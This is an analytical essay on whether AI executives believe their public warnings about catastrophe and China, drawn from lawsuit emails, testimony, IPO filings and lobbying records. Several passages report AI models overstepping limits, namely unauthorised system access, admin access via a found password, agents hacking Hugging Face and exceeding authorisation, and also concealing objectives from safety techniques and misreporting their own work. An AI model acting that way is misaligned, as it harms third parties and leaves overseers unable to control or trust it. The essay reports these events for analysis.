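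Altman's email is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was writing to Musk, a rich man who had been warning about AI for a year. Musk's lawyers later argued that Altman had exploited this fear to get his money. A September 2017 email from Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, is more convincing. They told Musk that the company structure he wanted could give him sole control of AI as capable as people, and that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk was their most important donor, and he replied that he would stop funding them unless they committed to remaining a charity. Somebody who cared only about money would have had little reason to send that email. They also asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his "political goals", so even his partners were unsure of his motives.

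The founders were less candid about openness and money. The launch announcement said that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Three weeks later, Sutskever told Musk that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as AI came closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". This is one of the clearest cases of strategic framing in the record. Sutskever's reason for eventually withholding the science was that very capable AI could be dangerous in the wrong hands, so the email is also evidence that he believed in the danger.

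The announcement also said that donors had committed $1 billion. Musk had asked for a number much bigger than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless", and promised to cover whatever others did not. The charity eventually received about $130 million in donations. If Musk meant his promise, the founders were not lying when they made the claim, even though he chose the number for its effect.

Brockman wrote his personal notes from 2017 only for himself, which makes them the case's most direct evidence of what a founder thought. He asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that converting to a for-profit company without Musk would be "morally bankrupt". OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes selectively.

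That reply is stronger than it may seem. Suppose one in every 1,000 messages from an honest founder sounds cynical, and one in every 100 from a dishonest founder does. After 20,000 messages, the honest founder will have written about 20 such lines and the dishonest one about 200. A lawyer who needs ten to show a jury can find them in either case. Supran and Oreskes avoided this problem by also counting the documents that pointed the other way, but nobody can do that with exhibits picked by two hostile parties. A person can also want a billion dollars and fear AI, so the notes are much better evidence of Brockman's ambitions than of whether he believed the catastrophic-risk narrative.

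The trial damaged both parties' reputations. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) describes the trial as showing the flaws and "outsize ambitions" of the billionaires who steer AI. Musk, who presented himself as the charity's defender, had suggested in 2018 that OpenAI attach itself to his car company, Tesla.

### China in the emails and in the briefing

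The same emails provide some context for an episode retold in Transformer. In 2017, when Altman wanted billions of dollars for OpenAI, he described a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" to American intelligence officials. One official later judged that he had been making a sales pitch.

In the founders' published emails, the rival is nearly always Google. The main exception came on 21 July 2017, just after China announced its plan to lead in AI by 2030. Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news article about the plan and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. He said this was perhaps another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and suggested that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018 and a "government project" at some unknown later date.

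So at least two of the founders worried about China even when they were not talking to officials. They were also thinking about government involvement that summer, so a request for public money looks planned rather than improvised. But Musk feared theft, which is a different worry from fearing that a rival has its own crash programme. Altman was not on that exchange, but he had used the same comparison in May 2015, when he emailed Musk to ask whether the start-up investor that Altman ran should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". This suggests that at least the phrase came from Altman and not from a Chinese source.

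The official's conclusion is hard to assess. Someone with access to classified intelligence could find out that China had no such project, but this would show only that Altman was wrong. His request for billions does not show whether he believed the story, since a founder who did would have asked for money too. Notes on what evidence Altman offered, and whether he sent more when asked, would be much more useful.

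The published emails can't fill this gap. The lawsuit was about a charity and its money, so neither Musk's lawyers nor OpenAI's had much reason to produce messages about China, and the lack of any mention of a Chinese crash programme means little.

### What people said before they had a stake

A speaker's older statements can show whether a belief came before the interest it now serves. Altman expressed his fear of AI when he was an investor in start-ups and had little to gain from frightening people about it. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in a second post he called for governments to regulate it.

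At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal read Altman the sentence from his blog and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered the question about jobs. Gary Marcus, sitting beside him, told the senators that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear, and Altman then said that he feared causing "significant harm to the world". This was milder than what he had written on his blog eight years earlier. If he had been exaggerating the danger to get a licensing law, the hearing would have been the place to do it, but he may have held back because he thought senators would dismiss talk of extinction.

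His preferred policy changed more than his fear did. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released their models. OpenAI's attitude to racing changed as well. In its 2018 charter, the company worried that AGI development might become a competitive race without time for safety precautions. Seven years later, it cited the race with China in support of every request it made to the White House.

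Dario Amodei's early record is less clear. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper he co-wrote while working at Google, uses examples such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase, and says that researchers can study accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. The paper was meant to interest machine-learning researchers, many of whom thought talk of catastrophe was silly, so its writers had a good reason to leave it out. Because that choice may have been strategic, it doesn't show that Amodei only began to talk about catastrophe once he had a company to promote, as a critic could conclude.

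Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the AI safety funder Open Philanthropy, published a long argument in 2012 against donating to the best-known charity that warned about AI. By 2016 he had changed his mind and made the subject one of his foundation's priorities. Anthropic was founded five years later, so he did not change his mind because of its shares. But friendship may have influenced him. The foundation disclosed in 2017 that he shared a house with Dario Amodei and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

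Mark Zuckerberg's record gives more reason than most to doubt that he believed the race narrative he told. Transformer contrasts his 2018 warning to the Senate about Chinese competitors with his jog around Tiananmen Square two years before, when he was courting the Chinese government. Three months after the warning, Facebook registered a subsidiary in Hangzhou, China, with the stated purpose of helping Chinese start-ups, though the authorities quickly withdrew their approval. Someone can regard a country as a competitor and still want to sell there. But if Zuckerberg had thought that China's rise in technology threatened the United States, he would probably have hesitated before offering to help its start-ups.

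### Statements that carry legal risk

Lying under oath is a crime, so sworn testimony should be stronger evidence than a speech. How much stronger depends on whether anyone could prove the lie. The tobacco executives testified about their beliefs on nicotine, and prosecutors never charged them with perjury because proving what another person believed is very difficult. An executive who swears to a 10% chance of extinction is at about as little risk of prosecution. An oath is better at deterring lies about events, such as whether a meeting took place or who wrote a memo.

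In an October 2025 deposition in Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". His sworn testimony makes the memo's existence hard to dispute, but the accusation is less secure because he said that most of his evidence had come from one colleague, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked all of it with the people involved. The memo was about how Altman treated executives. It is a reason to want corroboration for Altman's claims about China or extinction, but it doesn't show that any of them were false.

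When a company sells shares to the public, American law also lets buyers sue over false statements or misleading omissions in the offering document. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that this includes stated opinions the company did not hold, so a court may have to decide whether the company believed what it said.

Anthropic submitted its IPO filing on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in the filing by Musk's SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives the length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta, and says that no other company in modern history has gone to such "existential extremes". Musk has said publicly that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of destroying humanity. If Mills is right, SpaceX,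 which owns Musk's AI company, gave investors a milder account of the risks than Musk has given the public.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, sets the filing beside Amodei's public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. The filing includes the existential risk warning from the leaked prospectus and acknowledges that people "within our organization" share the concern. None of the passages that Nolan, Mills and Ortutay quote contains a probability. The filing therefore warns of the same outcome as Amodei but commits the company to much less about its likelihood.

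Anthropic also faces more legal risk from understating a danger than from overstating it. Buyers could sue if it understated one and its shares collapsed, but they would have nothing to complain about if an overstated danger had let them buy the shares for too little. Anthropic therefore has reason to include even a very unlikely disaster.

Anthropic's disclosures about things that have already happened are harder to explain as legal caution. Mills reports that, by the company's own account, four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to get administrator access, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure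 how well they follow human intentions "may decline". Because these are factual claims that a court could check, they make it much harder to argue that the company's public warnings are unfounded.

Nolan also mentions Anthropic's admission that an AI catastrophe might cause more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover. That could worry an investor as much as a citizen, but Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little about the risks to everybody else. Because the law does not require Anthropic to discuss those risks, its lawyers were answering a narrower question than the one Amodei addresses in his essays, which limits what the filing can show about the company's beliefs.

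The filing seems more restrained than Amodei about the race with China. Nolan reports that it contains a warning that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states, and a commitment to work with free societies against this.

### Insiders and the companies they leave

Employees can describe what their employers say in private, and sometimes suffer consequences for it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) treated the warning as a problem for the lawyers who would soon have to describe the danger to investors.

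For years, outsiders could infer very little from the silence of former OpenAI staff. Until May 2024, the company asked people who left to sign a promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox revealed this, Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take the shares back. He may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

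In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that the three had committed a "breach of trust", that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

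Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly if they had been discussing something else. To judge, an outsider would need to see the messages to METR and know how the company treated employees who shared equally sensitive information about other subjects, such as a new product. Without that, the case is weak evidence about what OpenAI's leaders believe, because a company might dismiss people for leaking even if it took the danger seriously, or for being inconvenient if it did not.

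An earlier dismissal concerned the race narrative. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 and said he had leaked information. He said the document he shared was a harmless set of ideas about safety, and that he was really fired for a memo warning the board that the company's security was too weak to stop Chinese spies. OpenAI denied that the memo led to his dismissal. Whoever is right, he raised the threat from China internally before he published his essay or started his fund, even though it annoyed his employer, and that is better evidence of his sincerity than anything in the essay.

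### Whose files are missing

These records come mostly from a few companies that were sued or that employees left in anger. Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI's email public, but no comparable case has done the same for Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia, Palantir or the foundations that fund AI safety work. OpenAI's leaders may look more calculating than the others only because outsiders have read more of their email. Lobbying and spending records cover more of these groups, but they show only what people did, not what they said to one another.

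Leaks have a similar bias, because an employee has no story to offer a reporter when executives say the same thing in private as in public.

People also write private messages with outsiders in mind. In July 2025 WIRED published a message in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. He argued that staying at the frontier would be much harder without their money, and he expected accusations of hypocrisy. The message fits his public view that it matters who builds powerful AI first, but it also shows him compromising on his public opposition to authoritarian governments when money was at stake. However, any of the hundreds of employees he was addressing could leak the message, so he may have written it partly to defend the decision if it became public. Sutskever was afraid that his memo about Altman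 would leak, so he sent it to the directors in a form that would delete itself.

A fairer comparison would need the same kind of sample from every party. A congressional committee could demand that two AI developers, a chipmaker, an investor and a safety foundation hand over every message from the same three months that mentions China or extinction. Researchers who did not know which organisation had written each message could then classify them all by one published rule. Exxon's critics had to work with the documents that had become public, and they needed documents spanning nearly 40 years to make their case.

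## Comparing what claimants say with what they do and spend

Few AI companies have had to disclose internal documents, but outsiders can see how they all lobby, make deals and release products. This conduct is therefore the best evidence for comparing OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. It needs more interpretation than an internal email, because a company usually has several reasons for what it does.

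### Four tests

An observer can ask four questions about any speaker's conduct:

- Does the act cost the speaker more than it costs the speaker's rivals? A delay that binds a whole industry may leave the company that proposed it no worse off.
- Is it what somebody with the stated belief would do? The observer should answer this before looking at the conduct, since almost any act can be made to look consistent afterwards.
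- Does the speaker's position stay the same when the speaker's interest changes?
- Does the speaker tell every audience the same thing? Stressing jobs to one committee and security to another is normal, but asking one for a rule and the other to drop it is not.

Sincere people can fail any of these tests. A company may change its position because it has learned something, or settle for a weak bill because a strong one would not pass. Failing a test is evidence of insincerity only if insincere people would fail it more often than sincere people.

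### OpenAI and the rules it asked for

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Eight days later, he said in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. *Time* magazine later published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022, arguing that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system.

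OpenAI seems to have asked for a rule in the United States and for a looser one in Europe, but the rules were different. Altman wanted licences for the most capable models, whereas the European dispute was partly about models already in use. Someone who feared only future models could take both positions, but so could a company that wanted to sell its current models freely and make things harder for later competitors.

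California's SB 1047 was a better test, because it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, when chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should make the rules for frontier models. Two former OpenAI researchers replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and was opposing it now that there was a real bill.

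Someone who believed in the risk might well prefer a federal law, but would then have pressed for one after the state bill failed. OpenAI instead asked the White House for a voluntary partnership, and by May 2025 Altman opposed requiring approval before release. His company's interest had changed since 2023, when OpenAI was the clear leader and licences would have hindered companies trying to catch up. By 2025 it had close rivals, one of them Chinese, and licences could have delayed its own products. The presidency had also changed hands, so Altman may have been adapting to his company's interest, the new administration, or both.

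OpenAI's leaders do not all act alike either. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million of their own money to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light regulation. In October 2026, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

### A shelved model

OpenAI's conduct in the summer and autumn of 2026 fits Altman's original warning better. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused parts of its training for two weeks, and Kahn reported in August that some of its largest training runs were still on hold.

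On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, the following month. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, named two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor. One tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

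Only OpenAI bore the cost of this decision, but the cost was probably small. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. Customers therefore already had new models, and OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision also became public the day before President Trump gathered technology executives in Washington, when a reputation for restraint would have been useful.

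The likelihood ratio introduced earlier shows how much this act should count. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that OpenAI's leaders believe a model like this could contribute to a catastrophe. Suppose also that believers would have a 60% chance of shelving a model with these results. Leaders who only pretend to believe this might still shelve it for ordinary business reasons. Companies don't want to buy a coding agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, and another incident so soon after the attack on Hugging Face could have brought lawsuits or new laws. If pretenders would have a 40% chance of shelving it, the ratio is 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5, and the probability that the leaders are believers rises from 50% to 60%.

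The table shows how the answer changes with the assumption about pretenders and the observer's starting point, with the chance for believers held at 60%.

| Chance that pretenders would shelve the model | Likelihood ratio | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 60% | 86% | 96% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| 55% | 1.1 | 21% | 52% | 81% |

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is strong evidence of sincerity if pretenders would almost always have released it, but weak evidence if the model was simply a bad product. The second view seems closer to the truth, because both of the failures Jain named would annoy a paying customer. If OpenAI had shelved a popular, obedient model because it could help someone make a virus, ordinary business reasons would explain the decision less well, and 10% might be a fair guess at the chance that a pretender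 would do the same.

A single shelved model is also a selected case. Outsiders would need to know how many models with equally bad results OpenAI had released, but companies seldom publish test results for models they never release.

### Anthropic's promises and releases

Anthropic's early conduct fits its warnings well. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for research instead of selling it. The company explained in a 2023 statement that it did not want to speed up AI progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and took most of the consumer market. The delay therefore probably hurt Anthropic's business a great deal, though nobody knew beforehand how popular chatbots would be.

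Four years later, on 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, two months after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. The research group Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* that the model had the highest score yet on its index of AI capabilities. After the release, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Someone who believed Amodei's warnings could still release a model that was already finished and tested, because the danger he stresses comes mostly from building stronger ones, but each record score also gives competitors a reason to hurry.

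Anthropic has also weakened a safety commitment. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, *Time* reported that the company had dropped this commitment, and that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, saw little sense in stopping alone while competitors went ahead. The new policy promised a delay only if Anthropic's leaders thought both that the company was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

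A company sacrifices nothing by promising to stop until the time comes to stop. Anthropic's original promise was therefore weak evidence of belief when made, and would have become strong evidence only if the company had kept it at a real sacrifice. A company that was only pretending to believe might drop such a promise to avoid the inconvenience, but a sincere one might also drop it if it had expected other companies to make the same promise and found that they did not keep pace. By November both new conditions arguably held, since Anthropic had the top-scoring model and Amodei was warning of grave danger. The six-week delay may be what the policy now requires in practice, which is much less than the 2023 version seemed to promise.

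Some of Anthropic's other decisions were more expensive. In 2025 it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, and Amodei has put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. The decision is good evidence that he means what he says about authoritarian governments, although it also earned goodwill among lawmakers worried about China. In early 2026 the company fought the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, while Trump administration officials called it "woke", according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). If Anthropic had cared only about access to officials, it would have given way.

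### The bill Anthropic circulated privately

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Observers can compare what the company asked for in this bill with what it asked for publicly in the essay Amodei published in June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the bill's contents.

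| Question | Amodei's essay, June | Leaked draft, October |
|---|---|---|
| Who may test models? | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Evaluators who need no licence |
| When may the government block a model? | When it finds an unacceptable risk in light of an outside assessment | Only after showing a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| What happens to state laws? | Amodei says that Anthropic helped to pass laws in California, New York and Illinois | The federal law would override some state laws |

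Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

This is a poor result on the test about audiences. The essay told its readers that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model, whereas the draft would have made this very difficult. A court would need evidence of imminent catastrophe, but the purpose of testing a model before release is to find dangers while they are still uncertain.

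Anthropic's interest had also changed since the essay, because the Commerce Department had ordered it to withdraw its two best models for a time. This gave the company a selfish reason to want judges involved, but also a respectable one, since it had learned how officials may use such a power. Amodei had asked for protection against political favouritism before the order, but the draft went much further than he had.

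Anthropic may simply have been trying to write something Republicans would pass. Rogelberg (2026), in Fortune, judged that a patchwork of state rules favours Anthropic and its allies. If so, overriding state laws was a concession. The company had behaved similarly over SB 1047. It asked for amendments that removed a new state agency and limited what officials could do before any harm occurred, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill.

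In late November Amodei again called for government power to block models, including during training. He has therefore kept his position publicly even after such a power hurt his company. A better test would be whether Anthropic lobbies for the stronger bill that safety advocates prefer or works quietly to replace it with its own.

### Nvidia and the Chinese market

Nvidia argues that export controls harm America by leaving the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. It also estimated that the controls would cost it $50 billion in sales, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. Nvidia spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, up from $640,000 in 2024, and the U.S. government then lifted its ban on selling advanced chips to China.

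The amount Nvidia spent on its campaign is almost no evidence that it believed its own claims. If half of the $50 billion would have been profit, $4.9 million was worth spending even if it raised the chance of lifting the ban by only one in 5,000. A company that privately thought the sales would help China's army could have made the same calculation.

Wanting America to win and wanting to sell chips mostly call for the same conduct from Nvidia, but a dispute in 2025 partly separated the two motives. Senators proposed requiring chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The rule would have been an inexpensive way to help American developers win, at least while chips were scarce. Nvidia opposed it, saying the company already served its American customers and the rule would restrict competition. This opposition fits Nvidia's interest in sales better than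 a general wish for America to win, but it also fits the company's own definition of winning, in which the whole world runs on American chips.

Other chipmakers have the same interest in exports but don't always argue as Nvidia does. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* quotes Lisa Su, the chief executive of Nvidia's rival AMD, saying that the most advanced chips "should be export controlled", though she also wanted to spread American technology abroad. AMD sells far fewer AI chips, so accepting some controls costs it less. Still, Su's answer shows that a company that sells chips can support some controls on them.

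In November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *Financial Times* that China was "going to win the AI race". Nvidia soon published a softer statement in which he said that China was "nanoseconds behind" and that it was vital for America to win. The forecasts differ, but he could use either to argue for fewer restrictions. This suggests that he was surer of the policy than of the forecast.

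Nvidia's interest in exporting chips has not changed, so nobody has yet seen the company argue against that interest. If Beijing permanently closed its market to American chips, Nvidia would have much less to gain from attacking export controls. If it kept attacking them anyway, and lost some goodwill by doing so, that would be the best evidence that its CEO, Jensen Huang, believes his argument against them.

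### Meta and Andreessen Horowitz

Meta warns about China, but Chinese businesses advertising to customers abroad brought in about $18 billion in 2024, or 11% of Meta's revenue. The company could sell these advertisements and still fear Chinese AI. But it would lose a lot of money if relations between the United States and China broke down, so it probably takes its warnings no further than arguing against regulation at home.

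Meta's open-weight models are more revealing. A company that releases a model's weights, the numbers set during training, lets anyone download and alter the model, including people in China. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military use. Meta said that it had not authorised this and that one outdated model mattered little compared with China's own investment in AI.

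Whether Meta's releases match its stated belief depends on what it thinks the race is about. A company that expected the first country to build general AI to dominate the other would be unlikely to give the rival country free models, but one that thought America wins when the world builds on American technology would give away as many as possible. Mark Zuckerberg made roughly the second argument in July 2024, adding that Chinese spies would steal closed models anyway. A year later, after Meta had fallen behind and started an expensive effort to build superintelligence, he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. He gave safety as the reason, but his commercial interest had also changed.

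Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance and America would not. He proposed letting American companies build as fast as they could. His firm invests in such companies and would profit from this policy. One of them, the coding company Cursor, acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built a model on Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. There is no public sign that Andreessen Horowitz objected, though an investor who feared dependence on Chinese AI more than anything else might have been expected to. However, investors don't choose their companies' software, and Kimi was cheap and good.

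The super PAC network that Andreessen Horowitz helped to start promised to fight policies that would let China get ahead in AI, but its message to voters was different. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat. Two of the advertisements used slogans unrelated to AI or China. One, from the network's Democratic arm, praised a candidate in Utah who "fought back against MAGA", and another, in Texas, praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

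Public First, the network on the other side, supports stronger safeguards and also divides its audience by party. It spends on Democrats through the Jobs and Democracy PAC and on Republicans through Defending Our Values. These labels show that donors on both sides thought something other than their views on AI would win votes, but they don't show that anyone is lying about AI.

### What the filings show

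American law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government, and super PACs to report their donors and expenses. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

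Other counts are lower. 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026) puts the same three companies' third-quarter lobbying spending at nearly $6 million. For the second quarter, Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reports $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI. Those add up to $4.4 million, while POGO's percentages imply about $6.1 million. POGO may have added fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately.

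Meta spent far more than any of them. It reported $7.1 million in the first quarter and nearly $6 million in the second, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives $5.9 million for the third. The nine-month total of about $19 million roughly equals POGO's figure for the other three combined. Meta also lobbies on many other subjects, such as privacy and children's safety online, so the totals do not show how much it cares about AI rules.

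The two large super PAC networks are easier to compare because both exist to influence AI policy. Most of the figures in the next table come from a tracker by the writer Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. The Public First figures end in late October, before the election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
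| Raised by its super PACs | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Spent on races | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Largest race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |
| Largest named donors | Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Amodei, $1 million; five other Anthropic employees, $2.2 million |
| Linked group that can hide its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

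The table understates the safety side's money. Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the second network, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic has disclosed giving at least $20 million, but most of the other donors are unknown. Filings therefore identify the source of about 93% of the money that Leading the Future's super PACs raised, but of a much smaller share of the safety side's money. Leading the Future has undisclosed money too. In February it announced that it had raised more than $125 million, well above the amount in the filings (Axios, *The AI influence network's power players*, 2026).

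According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the company's gift on elections. This condition matters less than it seems to, because a group with $20 million for research and issue advertising can spend more of its other donations on candidates.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations to such groups by AI companies, executives and investors before the midterm elections at over $180 million. The center wants stricter limits on political money and treats the donations as one industry's effort to drown out the public. But much of the money went to opposing sides. Anthropic outspent OpenAI on lobbying in each of the first two quarters, and Public First outspent its rival in the race over Bores, the New York legislator, who lost anyway. This spending also contradicts Brendan Steinhauser,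 who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety and complains in POGO's article that "all of the money" is against regulation.

### Why spending does not reveal belief

The most it makes sense to spend on a political outcome is the value of winning multiplied by how much the spending raises the chance of winning. If an investor would lose $10 billion under a new testing law, a campaign that reduced the law's chance of passing by one percentage point would be worth up to $100 million to them. A donor who believes the law would prevent harm worth $10 billion to them, and who could raise its chance of passing by one point, should also be willing to spend up to $100 million.

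The filings would show the same figure for both. They can reveal that each side cares a great deal about the law, but not whether its motive is profit, fear for humanity or patriotism. The investor may even agree that the law would prevent harm, but expect someone else to suffer that harm.

Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic would give its policy proposals "substantial financial backing", and called this one of its first steps to "signal our seriousness". Its lobbying so far is too cheap to be much of a signal, because a company that did not believe its own warnings could easily afford it. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying and took in more than $11.5 billion, or about 17 cents for every $1,000 of revenue. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards among the subjects it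 lobbied on.

Personal donations can be a little more useful as evidence of belief, because donors give up their own money. Peter Lofgren, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, gave $999,900. That may be a larger share of his wealth than $25 million is of Andreessen's, so a reader who compares only the dollar amounts could badly misjudge who cares more. But Lofgren's employer might gain from the policies he supports.

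Where a group spends can show what it hopes to get. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and that Leading the Future spent mostly in safe seats. Money is unlikely to change the result in a safe seat, but it can earn the gratitude of someone who will almost certainly be in Congress. This spending is more consistent with seeking access to lawmakers than with trying to persuade voters about China.

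### Building what one fears

Building AI does not by itself show that a company's leaders are pretending when they say it could kill everyone, even though their conduct seems inconsistent with that belief. The usual defence, which can be true, is that others would build AI regardless, so the world is better off if careful people are among those leading its development.

Suppose a founder thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if she stays out of the industry. By joining, she could develop better safety methods and persuade governments to act, which would lower the chance by three percentage points. But adding a competitor would also make everyone hurry, which would raise it. If the extra haste adds one point, the chance falls to 18%, and she should join. If it adds five, the chance rises to 22%, and she should stay out. She could greatly fear AI and reach either answer. Nobody can measure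 either effect, and someone who would become rich by joining has a strong reason to guess that the extra haste is small.

Someone feigning belief would offer the same defence, so hearing it should not change an observer's view of whether the speaker is sincere. Nvidia also uses a version of it, arguing that Huawei will sell chips to China if Nvidia doesn't. Meta has similarly argued that Chinese open models will spread if American ones don't.

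The defence that stopping alone would achieve nothing also becomes more true as more people act on it. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and several of them later feared what their co-founders would do with OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic, partly to put safety first. Each new company gave the others more reason to believe the defence.

Even if the defence is right, it justifies staying close enough to the frontier to have influence, but not necessarily setting records. It also gives no reason to oppose a rule that would bind every competitor, because such a rule would remove the problem that the company says forces it to continue. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is therefore harder to defend on these grounds than its decision to build ChatGPT, although the company could reply that a California law would not bind developers in China.

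Someone who believes AI is dangerous but builds it only because others do should want a way for everyone to stop together and accept inspections that would reveal cheating. The heads of the largest American laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September, and Gold reports that AI laboratories were discussing antitrust law in Washington that autumn. Competitors who agree to slow down may break that law, so a company that seriously wanted an agreement would have to ask for permission, but companies that wanted a cartel would ask for it too. An observer could tell more from the terms of the proposed agreement, such as whether the companies would let outsiders check their training runs and whether the leading company would give up any of its lead.
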